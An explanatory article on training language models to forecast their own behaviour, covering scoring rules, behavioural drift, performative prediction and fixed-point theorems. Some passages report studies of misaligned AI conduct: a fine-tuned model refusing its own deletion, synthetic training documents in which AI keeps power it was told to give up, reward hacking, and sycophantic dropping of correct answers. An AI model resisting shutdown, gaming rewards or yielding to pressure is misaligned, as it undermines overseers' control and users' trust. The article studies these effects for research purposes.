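# Models trained to forecast their own behaviour: self-fulfilling predictions and fixed points

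## What it means to train a model to forecast itself

A self-prediction is a language model's answer to a question about what it would do, produced without first doing it. For example, a researcher might ask a model what the second character of its answer would be if it were given the prompt "What's the next animal? sheep, lion, cow". Suppose the model says "a". The researcher then sends the bare prompt in a fresh conversation, and the self-prediction is right if the model answers "cat" but wrong if it answers "bear". The model's response to the bare prompt is called its object-level behaviour, and researchers check self-predictions against it.

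In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained several large models to answer such questions. They asked about a letter instead of the whole reply because a model can answer "what would your output be?" by ignoring the hypothetical wording and responding to the prompt inside it. A question about a property of the reply requires a further step. They also asked whether a number would be even, whether the reply would start with a vowel, and whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions. They allowed no written reasoning before the answer, because a model could otherwise write out the animal and read off the letter.

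Anyone who wants to know the second letter can run the prompt, so Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks have no practical use. Self-prediction would be useful in situations that are hard to test. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point to long tasks in which a model uses tools or deals with several parties. Tests of these are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully, and existing tests cover a small fraction of what a deployed model will meet. A developer would like to ask the model whether it would misuse a tool, or drop a correct answer when a user pushes back, but it would be unwise to rely on the reply at present. Blandfort and Pawar compared twelve models' descriptions of their own conduct with their measured conduct on nine evaluations, and found an average correlation of +0.04, close to zero. The models' answers to the same questions about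 AI agents in general correlated somewhat better, at +0.16. Training can help on narrow questions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it substantially improved models' predictions of whether their answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. But training also changes the model whose behaviour is being forecast.

### Weights, training and sampling

A language model is a long calculation that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The calculation runs on billions of stored numbers, the weights, and whatever the model can do depends on their values. To train it, developers supply an input together with a target output and compute the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model's output fits the target. Gradient descent is the procedure that then adjusts the weights. For each weight w it finds the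 slope of the loss L, meaning how much L would rise if w rose slightly, and takes a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over many examples. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model after its main training, usually with a smaller and more specialized set of examples. In self-prediction training, each example pairs a wrapped question with a fact about what the model did when it received the bare prompt.

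The calculation yields probabilities, and sampling then picks the output by a random draw. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options, because sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the share of "cat" rises from 60% to about 78%, and at temperature 0 the model outputs "cat" every time. The correct forecast therefore depends on the temperature. If the model has to forecast the second character of its output, the answer at temperature 0 is always "a". At temperature 1, "cat" and "bat" together make it "a" in 70% of draws, so a perfect forecast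 would give "a" a probability of 70%.

Entropy measures how spread out such probabilities are. For an event with probability q, it is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), in bits. This is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.88 bits at 70%, 0.37 bits at 93%, and zero for a certainty. Low entropy makes behaviour easy to forecast, for the model or anyone else.

An ordinary language model uses the same weights to describe its behaviour as to produce it. For example, the same weights compute the replies to "what would the second character be?" and to the animal prompt alone, and the two inputs share most of their text. Many fine-tuning methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, but these are also applied to every prompt. So a gradient step that improves the forecast will generally also change the behaviour.

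A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose the model forecasts an "a" with probability 30% but produces one 70% of the time, and suppose a single weight scales the odds of both. Training raises the forecast to the recorded 70%, which changes its odds from 3:7 to 7:3, a factor of about 5.4. The same weight multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 5.4 as well, so the model now produces an "a" 93% of the time and the forecast of 70% is wrong again. In a real network, with billions of weights, the coupling between forecast and behaviour is much looser, and it may run in the opposite direction or be close to zero. The resulting change in object-level behaviour is usually called drift, and its size has to be measured because it can't be inferred from the fact that the weights are shared.

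### The squared loss and its two parts

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had an incentive to "hedge" by reporting whatever would do well under the scoring system instead of what they expected the weather to do. Brier proposed scoring forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

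Take the yes-or-no question "would the second character of your answer be 'a'?" The true answer is yes with probability q, and the model forecasts yes with probability p. When the answer turns out to be yes the loss is (1 − p)², and when it is no the loss is p². On average, then,

expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Multiplying out both sides confirms the second equality. The term (p − q)² is the forecast's inaccuracy, and it is zero when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) does not contain p and remains even when the forecast is perfect. It measures how unpredictable the behaviour is, and equals 0.25 when q is 0.5, 0.21 when q is 0.7, and zero when the model always does the same thing.

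Brier's own example has these numbers in it. It rained on three of ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill at telling one occasion from another does best by forecasting 0.3 every time. The loss is then 0.21, all of it unpredictability. A forecaster who puts 0.2 every time gets 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is the squared gap between 0.2 and 0.3. (Brier's published figures are 0.42 and 0.44, because that version of the score adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain".)

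The same split holds for every strictly proper score, not just squared error. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives it as a divergence between forecast and truth plus an entropy of the truth. For the squared loss, the entropy term is q(1 − q). Language models are ordinarily trained to minimize the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For this loss, the entropy term is the entropy in bits described above, up to the choice of logarithm.

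*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Squared loss is strictly proper because, with q fixed, the forecast p affects the expected loss only through (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. The absolute difference between p and the outcome also looks like a reasonable rule, but it is not proper. When q = 0.7, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

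All of this holds q fixed. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the case for honesty under proper scoring assumes the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. They study what happens when q depends on p through a response function, which gives the behaviour resulting from each forecast. A meteorologist can't lower the loss by making the rain more predictable, but when the same weights produce both the forecast and the behaviour, training can lower the loss by reducing either (p − q)² or q(1 − q).

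How strongly the training itself pushes the model towards regular behaviour depends on where the outcomes come from. If the developer recorded the model's answers once, before training began, the q in the training loss is a constant. Any change in the live behaviour is then a side effect, and could make that behaviour less regular as easily as more. If the outcomes come fresh from the model as it trains, and the weight updates take account of how the weights affect those outcomes, more regular behaviour directly lowers the loss. In both cases, a tester who runs the finished model gets one number that combines the two terms.

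### Three possible results

After self-prediction training, a model's forecast may match its current behaviour or only its behaviour before training. The behaviour may also have become easier for any forecaster to predict. Each row below starts from the same model, which forecasts a 30% chance of something it does 70% of the time, and gives the loss a tester would measure by running the trained model again.

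| State of the model | Forecast p | Present behaviour q | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.370 |
| True of the old model only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.330 |
| True of the old model only, behaviour easier | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.118 |
| True of the present model, behaviour unchanged | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
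| True of the present model, behaviour easier | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

A tester who checks the 0.70 forecasts against the old records will find an expected loss of 0.21 in all three rows where they appear, and will conclude that training worked equally well each time. To tell those rows apart, the tester has to run the trained model on the bare prompts again and compare its forecasts with its current behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on their own behavioural records and found that one partly described itself as it was before fine-tuning.

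Even with re-measurement, a falling loss is poor evidence of a better forecast. In the toy case, the forecast ends up 23 points away from the truth, yet its loss of 0.118 is lower than the 0.21 of a perfect forecast of the unchanged behaviour.

A model can forecast its behaviour more accurately and also become easier to forecast. In the last row of the table, the forecast is exactly right and the behaviour has become more uniform. The loss has fallen by 0.305, of which 0.160 comes from closing the gap between forecast and behaviour and 0.145 from the behaviour becoming less varied. Someone who sees only the total cannot work out this split.

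Accuracy, the more common measure in experiments, can also rise just because a model's behaviour has become easier to predict. Binder and colleagues compare their models with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, whatever the prompt. If a model's number completions are even 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time. If training raises the share of even completions to 95%, the same guess is right 95% of the time, and a model that had learned only to output "even" would seem to have become much better at forecasting itself. Binder and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, and they tried to correct for it by matching the entropy of the test answers before and after training.

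Whether it is a problem for a model to become easier to predict depends on what the forecast is for. A developer who only wants the model's statements to come true may not mind if its behaviour becomes more uniform, as long as that behaviour is acceptable. But the change is a problem if the developer wanted to find out what the original model was like, because the trained model no longer behaves the same way.

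A perfectly accurate forecast doesn't show whether training changed the forecast or the behaviour. Suppose a model starts with a forecast of 0.30 and a behaviour of 0.70. Training might raise the forecast to 0.70 or lower the behaviour to 0.30. Either change closes the gap and gives a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Telling them apart requires a record of the model's behaviour before training to compare with a new measurement.

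## How a self-forecast changes behaviour, and when it can still be true

A self-prediction can change a model's behaviour without any change to its weights, if the prediction stays in the conversation or someone acts on it. Training can also lead a model to act out what it has learned to write about itself, or what it has read about AI systems in general. Anyone who wants a true forecast has to allow for these effects, and sometimes no forecast, or more than one, would be true.

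### From training text to behaviour

The same weights produce a model's self-descriptions and its behaviour, so training it to describe itself as cautious will probably change its behaviour, but not necessarily towards caution. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether behaviour follows self-description. They fine-tuned five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to: the model's weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 dialogues for each version contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. One version learned only that it is a particular set of weights and that it ends when no copy is left. When a maintainer in a test scenario proposed to delete every copy, this version refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Refusals rose by 52 points in the running-process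 version and by 8 in the goal version. Refusals of other changes mostly fell, so the training had not just made the models more likely to refuse any change. But the models were choosing between labelled options in a written scenario, and the training text described what the model is, not what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning on behavioural records, which is closer to self-prediction, also changed the behaviour those records described.

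Pretraining also exposes a model to descriptions of AI. In this first and longest stage of training, the model learns to continue a vast body of text, some of which shows AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls it self-fulfilling misalignment when a model trained on such depictions goes on to behave the same way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study of this hypothesis. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model got this text unfiltered. For another, they filtered out documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total, and replaced them with other documents. The remaining two got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the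 total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision. The AI acts in a misaligned way in one model's synthetic documents, for instance by keeping power it was told to give up, and in an aligned way in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had other language models write about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. They had none written for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

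| Text about AI in training | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it extended to scenarios unlike those in the documents. The misaligned documents added 6 points in scenarios that matched them and had no effect in others. The study therefore supports self-fulfilling alignment much better than self-fulfilling misalignment. The best evidence for the latter is the improvement after filtering, but the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable or not, so this result can't isolate the effect of the bad examples.

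All four models then went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the aligned documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. The model that had read the misaligned documents also ended up below the unfiltered one, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling description should cause. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. In a forum post on *Alignment Pretraining*, the team reports that harmless fine-tuning afterwards moved models part of the way back towards the rates they had before post-training.

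These models were too weak for tests with tools or long tasks, and the budget allowed only one training run per condition. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily. The aligned documents also explained why the AI rejected the other option, so a model may have learned the reasons for a choice without forming an expectation about itself and then fulfilling it.

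Later results are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which such effects survived reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), synthetic documents taught a model that reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) is compatible with being aligned. The model kept this belief under adversarial questioning and in debate, but the documents failed to stop reward hacking from making its behaviour worse in other areas.

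### Forecasts that stay in the conversation

A model's context, the text it is responding to, includes its own earlier answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how an earlier answer affects a later one. The model gets a question such as "Is chess a sport?", with "yes" or "no" already filled in as its answer, and then a different question about chess. The "yes" and "no" versions differ in exactly one token, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer. Across 22 models and 3,600 pairs of questions, the first answer shifted the second, though not always in the same direction. Armstrong also pushed each model's internal state a fixed amount towards "yes". This moved the second answer towards "no" for up to 21% of questions in three models without post-training, and for 96% in one post-trained model.

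Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, came closer to a self-forecast than Armstrong, whose questions were about chess, food and animals rather than the model. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about their intentions in a specific task and then the task itself, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one. On a test of sycophancy (giving way to other people's opinions), stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.47 in the same conversation and at −0.07 in separate ones. Between the two set-ups, stated intentions correlated at 0.59 and behaviour at −0.02, so the earlier exchange seems to have shaped the behaviour. On a test of honesty, the correlation between intentions and behaviour fell less, from 0.67 in the same conversation to 0.53 in separate ones.

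The sycophancy result doesn't show that the model's own statement caused the effect. The questionnaire asked about a particular policy, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it, so the question alone may have been enough. A fresh conversation can't separate the two explanations, because it removes both the questionnaire and the model's answers. Armstrong's method would separate them by keeping the question "would you give way?" in the context, changing only the forecast that follows it, and measuring how often the model gives way. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) at least shows that models that could see their first answer became more confident in it and less willing to change it, without any new information.

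### Forecasts that others act on

A forecast can also change the situation the model will face. Suppose a model predicts it will misuse a tool in 40% of cases. Its developer might restrict the tool, or a program might send those cases to a person, and the forecast would then be too high.

Most of the evidence for this route concerns forecasts about people. It comes from the study of performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data it is judged on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of predictions that make themselves more likely to come true and others that make themselves less likely to. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. But a school that predicts a student will not graduate may provide extra help, which makes graduation more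 likely. Similarly, when drivers all follow a navigation system to the fastest route, they can make that route slow.

### When a true forecast exists

As before, p is the forecast and q is the resulting behaviour. The response function f relates them by q = f(p). A forecast is true if f(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point of f.

When the forecast affects behaviour through the context, a researcher could measure f directly by inserting different forecasts and running the model many times with each. When it affects behaviour through training, f is a simplification, because two training runs can produce the same forecast but different behaviour. But f is exact in the toy case where one weight scales the odds of both forecast and behaviour. There, the odds of the behaviour are 49/9, or about 5.4, times the odds of the forecast, which gives f(p) = 49p/(9 + 40p). This equals p only at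 0 and 1, so no forecast between them can come true, however long training continues.

We can plot f as a curve, with the forecast p on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability of the behaviour on the vertical axis. True forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve cannot be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. If f is continuous, meaning that the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast is true.

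Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to more dimensions. Any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. The possible forecasts for a question with several answers form such a set, since each forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1.

If a model's behaviour doesn't change continuously with the forecast, there may be no true forecast. For example, if a model reads the forecast "yes" or "no" and always does the opposite, neither forecast can be true. A forecast that gives a probability can be true if the model responds gradually. With f(p) = 1 − p, the forecast 0.5 is true, though the behaviour is then as hard to predict as a coin toss. But if the model does the opposite of whichever answer the forecast makes likelier, and answers "yes" at exactly 0.5, the curve drops from 1 to 0 just past 0.5 without touching the diagonal,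 so no forecast is true. Sampling at temperature 0 can easily produce jumps like this, whereas at temperature 1 the behaviour shifts only as much as the model's probabilities do.

### The debate of 1954

Social scientists made this argument long before anyone applied it to machines. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to a published forecast and may make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied with Brouwer's theorem, using the example of a commodity's market price. Suppliers adjust to the published forecast, so the forecast affects the price. If the price varies continuously with the forecast and stays within bounds, some forecast will come true after everyone has reacted. Herbert Simon made the same case in 1954 for election polls, which may draw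 voters to the leading side (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing side (an underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness.

To find the fixed point, a forecaster must know how people would respond to every possible forecast, including how far they would believe it, as Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem proves that a true forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it, so they were too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulty is private prediction, which means working out what will happen when nobody hears the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty,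 there may not even be a statistically correct public prediction unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The theorem's assumption that the response is continuous is also an idealization, since votes come in whole numbers and a response measured in votes therefore changes in steps.

Palacio-Vera's own model separates people who do the opposite of what they expect from others ("hermits") from people who do the same ("trackers"). If there are enough hermits, people who learn from their mistakes settle into one stable pattern, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. Among trackers, as in a bank run, a public forecast that everyone believes can bring about what it predicts, even if no correct private forecast was possible. An AI model that goes along with whatever forecast it reads would be in the same position.

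### Accurate forecasts of any response

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster does not need continuity or prior knowledge of the response. The forecaster makes a forecast, observes the outcome, adjusts its rule and repeats this for n rounds. It then picks one of its n past rules at random for each new forecast. Perdomo proves that, with high probability, this forecaster's errors nearly average out, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

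The errors have to average out within groups of cases as well as overall. Let x be the known features of a case, y the outcome (1 or 0) and c(x, p) a test that gives more weight to some cases and forecasts than to others. The guarantee is that

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test c in a collection fixed in advance, where E is the average and ε is a small number. If the only test is c = 1, this says that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which is all that the 1954 papers asked for.

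One of Perdomo's examples shows that accuracy in this sense is weaker than it sounds. Let f(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5 and p − 0.01 above that. Since f(p) never equals p, no single forecast is true. But a forecaster can say 0.5 half of the time and slightly more than 0.5 the other half. The first forecast is 0.01 too low and the second is 0.01 too high, so they are right on average, and no test that varies smoothly with p can tell them apart. The same method works for the contrarian model that jumps from 1 to 0, even though each single forecast misses by about 0.5 and anyone who can distinguish 0.5 from 0.5001 knows exactly what the model will do.

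Perdomo's theorem also assumes that each outcome depends only on the case and the forecast just made. This is reasonable when the model's weights are fixed and the forecast is placed in its context. It fails when the forecaster learns by updating weights that also produce the behaviour, because an update for one question can change the model's responses to all the others.

Even a perfectly accurate forecast may be undesirable. In the same example, the accurate forecasts near 0.5 have an expected squared loss of 0.25, the highest of any forecast in that example. If the forecaster says 0 instead, the event happens 1% of the time and the expected loss is 0.01. The forecast of 0 is wrong by one percentage point, but it makes the event easier to predict. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should take this influence on events into account.

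### Several true forecasts

A response can also have more than one fixed point. If the slope of f is below 1 everywhere, f(p) − p always falls as p rises, so it can reach 0 only once. Several fixed points need a stretch where behaviour changes faster than the forecast. Suppose a model tends to go along with a confident forecast about whether it will drop a correct answer when a user pushes back, and its behaviour changes fastest when the forecast is near even odds. An S-shaped curve describes this:

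f(p) = 0.1 + 2.4p² − 1.6p³

The curve crosses the diagonal at about 0.15, 0.50 and 0.85, so all three forecasts are true. The model gives way 15% of the time with the lowest forecast and 85% with the highest, but these two forecasts have the same expected loss, 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. A developer who checks only the accuracy of the forecasts, or only the loss, cannot tell a model that rarely gives way from one that usually does.

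The blog post *Predictors as Agents* gives an example in which Bob suspects a colleague, Alice, and asks an AI system what she will do. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that Alice will support him, Bob makes peace, and she supports him. Either prediction would come true, so the choice between them decides how Bob and Alice get on. The post's argument about which prediction training would favour has since been withdrawn, and the existence of fixed points does not settle that question.

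### A straight-line response

The simplest response that shows feedback is a straight line. Suppose the chance that a model drops a correct answer depends on its forecast as follows:

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

When the model forecasts a rate of p, its actual rate is 0.1 + 0.7p. A forecast of 0 leads to a rate of 10%, a forecast of 50% to 45%, and a forecast of 100% to 80%. The forecast is true only if p = 0.1 + 0.7p, which gives p = 1/3. Any lower forecast underestimates the rate, and any higher forecast overestimates it.

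*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the general case, in which a forecast p leads to an outcome of a + bp, where a is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the forecast and b is the strength of the feedback. The fixed point is a/(1 − b), as long as b is not 1. If a is 0.1, the true forecast is 10% without feedback and about 33% with feedback of 0.7. Feedback of this strength also magnifies small differences between models, since raising a by one point raises the fixed point by 3.3 points. If b is negative, as with the drivers and the fastest route, a higher forecast makes the event less likely.

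The straight line can also be used to quantify Palacio-Vera's objection. A forecaster who takes b to be 0.6 instead of 0.7 will calculate a fixed point of 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The model then gives way 27.5% of the time, so the forecast misses by 2.5 points. Rounding the true forecast to 33% produces an error of only a tenth of a point. A forecaster who doesn't know a or b can still find 1/3 by repeatedly correcting the forecast against new observations, although this method doesn't work for every response.

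## Retraining on fresh records of the model's own behaviour

A developer can find a true forecast by repeated correction, measuring how often the model drops a correct answer, fine-tuning the model to forecast that rate, and repeating both steps. Suppose the response is again f(p) = 0.1 + 0.7p and the model starts with a forecast of 90%. It then drops the answer 73% of the time. Fine-tuning lowers the forecast to 73%, but the rate then falls to 61.1%. Further rounds bring the rate to 52.8% and 46.9%, towards the fixed point of 1/3. Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from 1/3 by 0.7, the slope of the line, so the forecast comes within one percentage point of 1/3 after twelve rounds.

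After each round, the forecast is accurate for the previous model but too high for the current one, by 12 points after the first round and 4 after the fourth.

### The general framework

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general theory of this procedure. In its framework, an institution that deploys a model with weights θ observes data from a distribution D(θ) that depends on those weights. D, called the distribution map, has no memory, so the same weights always produce the same distribution, whichever models were deployed earlier.

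Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss of the model θ on a data point Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Repeated risk minimization is the formal name for retraining. Each round finds the weights that best fit the data from the last model:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on fresh records of its own behaviour returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models, and a stable model need not be optimal.

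The framework carries over to self-prediction if the "population" that reacts to the model is the model itself.

| In the framework | In self-prediction |
|---|---|
| Weights θ | The weights that produce both forecast and behaviour |
| Data point Z | A question about the model's behaviour, paired with what the model did |
| Distribution map D(θ) | The records that a model with weights θ produces on the bare prompts |
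| One round of retraining | Measure behaviour, fine-tune on the record, measure again |
| Stable point | A model whose forecasts would not change if it trained on its own fresh records |

For a single yes-or-no question under squared loss, the forecast that best fits a record is the recorded rate. Retraining therefore sets the next forecast to f(p), as in the running example. A stable forecast is true if the model can learn to give any forecast for any question. But if the model can't tell two questions apart and gives way 20% of the time on one and 60% on the other, its best forecast for both is 40%, assuming equal numbers of each. That forecast could be stable and still be wrong for both questions.

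### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under conditions on the data and the loss. The distribution map must be ε-sensitive, which limits how far the data can move when the weights change:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it is moved. For an outcome coded as 1 or 0, W₁ is the difference between the two probabilities of a 1, so in the running example ε is the slope, 0.7.

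The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the weights, meaning that it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ. It must also be β-jointly smooth, so its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the weights or in the data.

Write G(θ) for the model that results from retraining on the data of θ. The theorem is that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖,

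and that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point from any start. For the squared loss on a forecast, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is simply ε < 1.

The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, that are each retrained once, giving G(θ) and G(θ′). Because G(θ′) is the best fit to the data of θ′, the gradient of the loss on those data is zero at G(θ′). The data of θ differ from those of θ′ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of that difference, so the gradient at G(θ′) on the data of θ has size at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Because the loss is strongly convex, this gradient also has size at least γ times the distance from G(θ′) to G(θ), where the loss on the data of θ is lowest. That distance is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖/γ.

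When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that repeated retraining converges to it. Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee uniqueness or convergence.

All this assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite records, Perdomo and colleagues need the stricter condition ε < γ/(2β), and they prove only that retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point and stays there. The running example, with ε = 0.7, satisfies the original condition but not the stricter one.

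### Responses that are too steep

The S-shaped response from the last section has a slope of 0.6 at its outer fixed points, 0.15 and 0.85, and 1.2 at the middle one, 0.50. A model that starts with a forecast of 0.40 moves to 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34, and eventually reaches 0.15. One that starts at 0.60 moves to 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66, and eventually reaches 0.85. Retraining moves the forecast away from 0.50 if it is even slightly off, so two copies of a model with slightly different initial forecasts could end up at opposite outer fixed points.

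With a slope below −1, each retraining overshoots the true forecast by more than the previous error. For example, if f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, kept between 0 and 1, the true forecast is 0.5. Starting at 0.55, the forecasts go to 0.44, 0.57, 0.41 and 0.60, and keep swinging wider until they alternate between 0 and 1. With a slope of exactly −1, the swings stay the same size.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never settles because no stable point exists, as with the contrarian model of the last section. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. If the first forecast is 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining sets the forecast to 1. The outcome is then 0, so retraining sets the forecast back to 0, and the cycle repeats.

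Weak influence doesn't guarantee convergence either if the loss lacks strong convexity. In another of their examples, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. The outcome then becomes negative, and the loss is lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore keeps switching θ between −1 and 1 however small ε is, although θ = 0 is stable.

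Some of these failures come from correcting too much at once. A developer could instead move the forecast only a fraction s of the way towards the measured rate, as a single gradient step does. If the measured rate is a linear function of the forecast with slope b, each update multiplies the forecast's distance from the fixed point by 1 − s(1 − b). With b = −1.2 and s = 0.5, the factor is −0.1 and the forecast settles almost immediately. With b = 1.2, the factor is above 1 for every s, so smaller steps only slow the forecast's movement away from the fixed point.

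Including older records in the training data has a similar effect. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that averaging the data from the last two rounds raises the permitted strength of influence from 1 to about 1.155, on a measure analogous to εβ/γ. In a simulated credit-scoring task, adding the previous round's data nearly halved the change in loss that each deployment caused.

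A developer could also retrain on every record collected so far. In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, each forecast is the average of all previous outcomes, and the forecasts run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.40, 0.5, 0.43, approaching one half. The behaviour keeps switching between yes and no, so a forecast near one half matches the average outcome but no individual outcome. Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved a general version of this result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They studied "no-regret" learning methods, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If an institution picks at random among all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is stable for any distribution map, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces.

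Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the required number of models to roughly d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of weights and ε is now the permitted excess loss. This is a great improvement for a small model, but a language model would still need billions of rounds, and the method assumes a convex loss. Randomizing among models also wouldn't give a developer one model with a true forecast. However, when influence is weak enough for the original theorem to apply, averaging the weights of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

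Farina and Perdomo argue that the assumption that predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly is false in many real cases. If a doctor treats every patient above a certain predicted risk, patients' outcomes change abruptly at that threshold. A program that blocks a tool whenever a model forecasts misuse above 40% would cause a similar jump.

Without that assumption, finding a single stable model can be very hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, even finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete. That is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This worst-case result concerns problems with many dimensions, and it holds even for a squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. For one question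 with a continuous response, a developer could find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The difficulty arises when a model answers thousands of questions and each forecast can affect its behaviour on the others.

### What survives for neural networks

The 2020 theorem doesn't apply to neural networks because their loss is not convex in their weights. Very different weights can compute the same function, and averaging two good sets of weights may produce a bad one. The theorem also assumes that each round of retraining finds the best possible fit, but fine-tuning stops after a limited number of steps.

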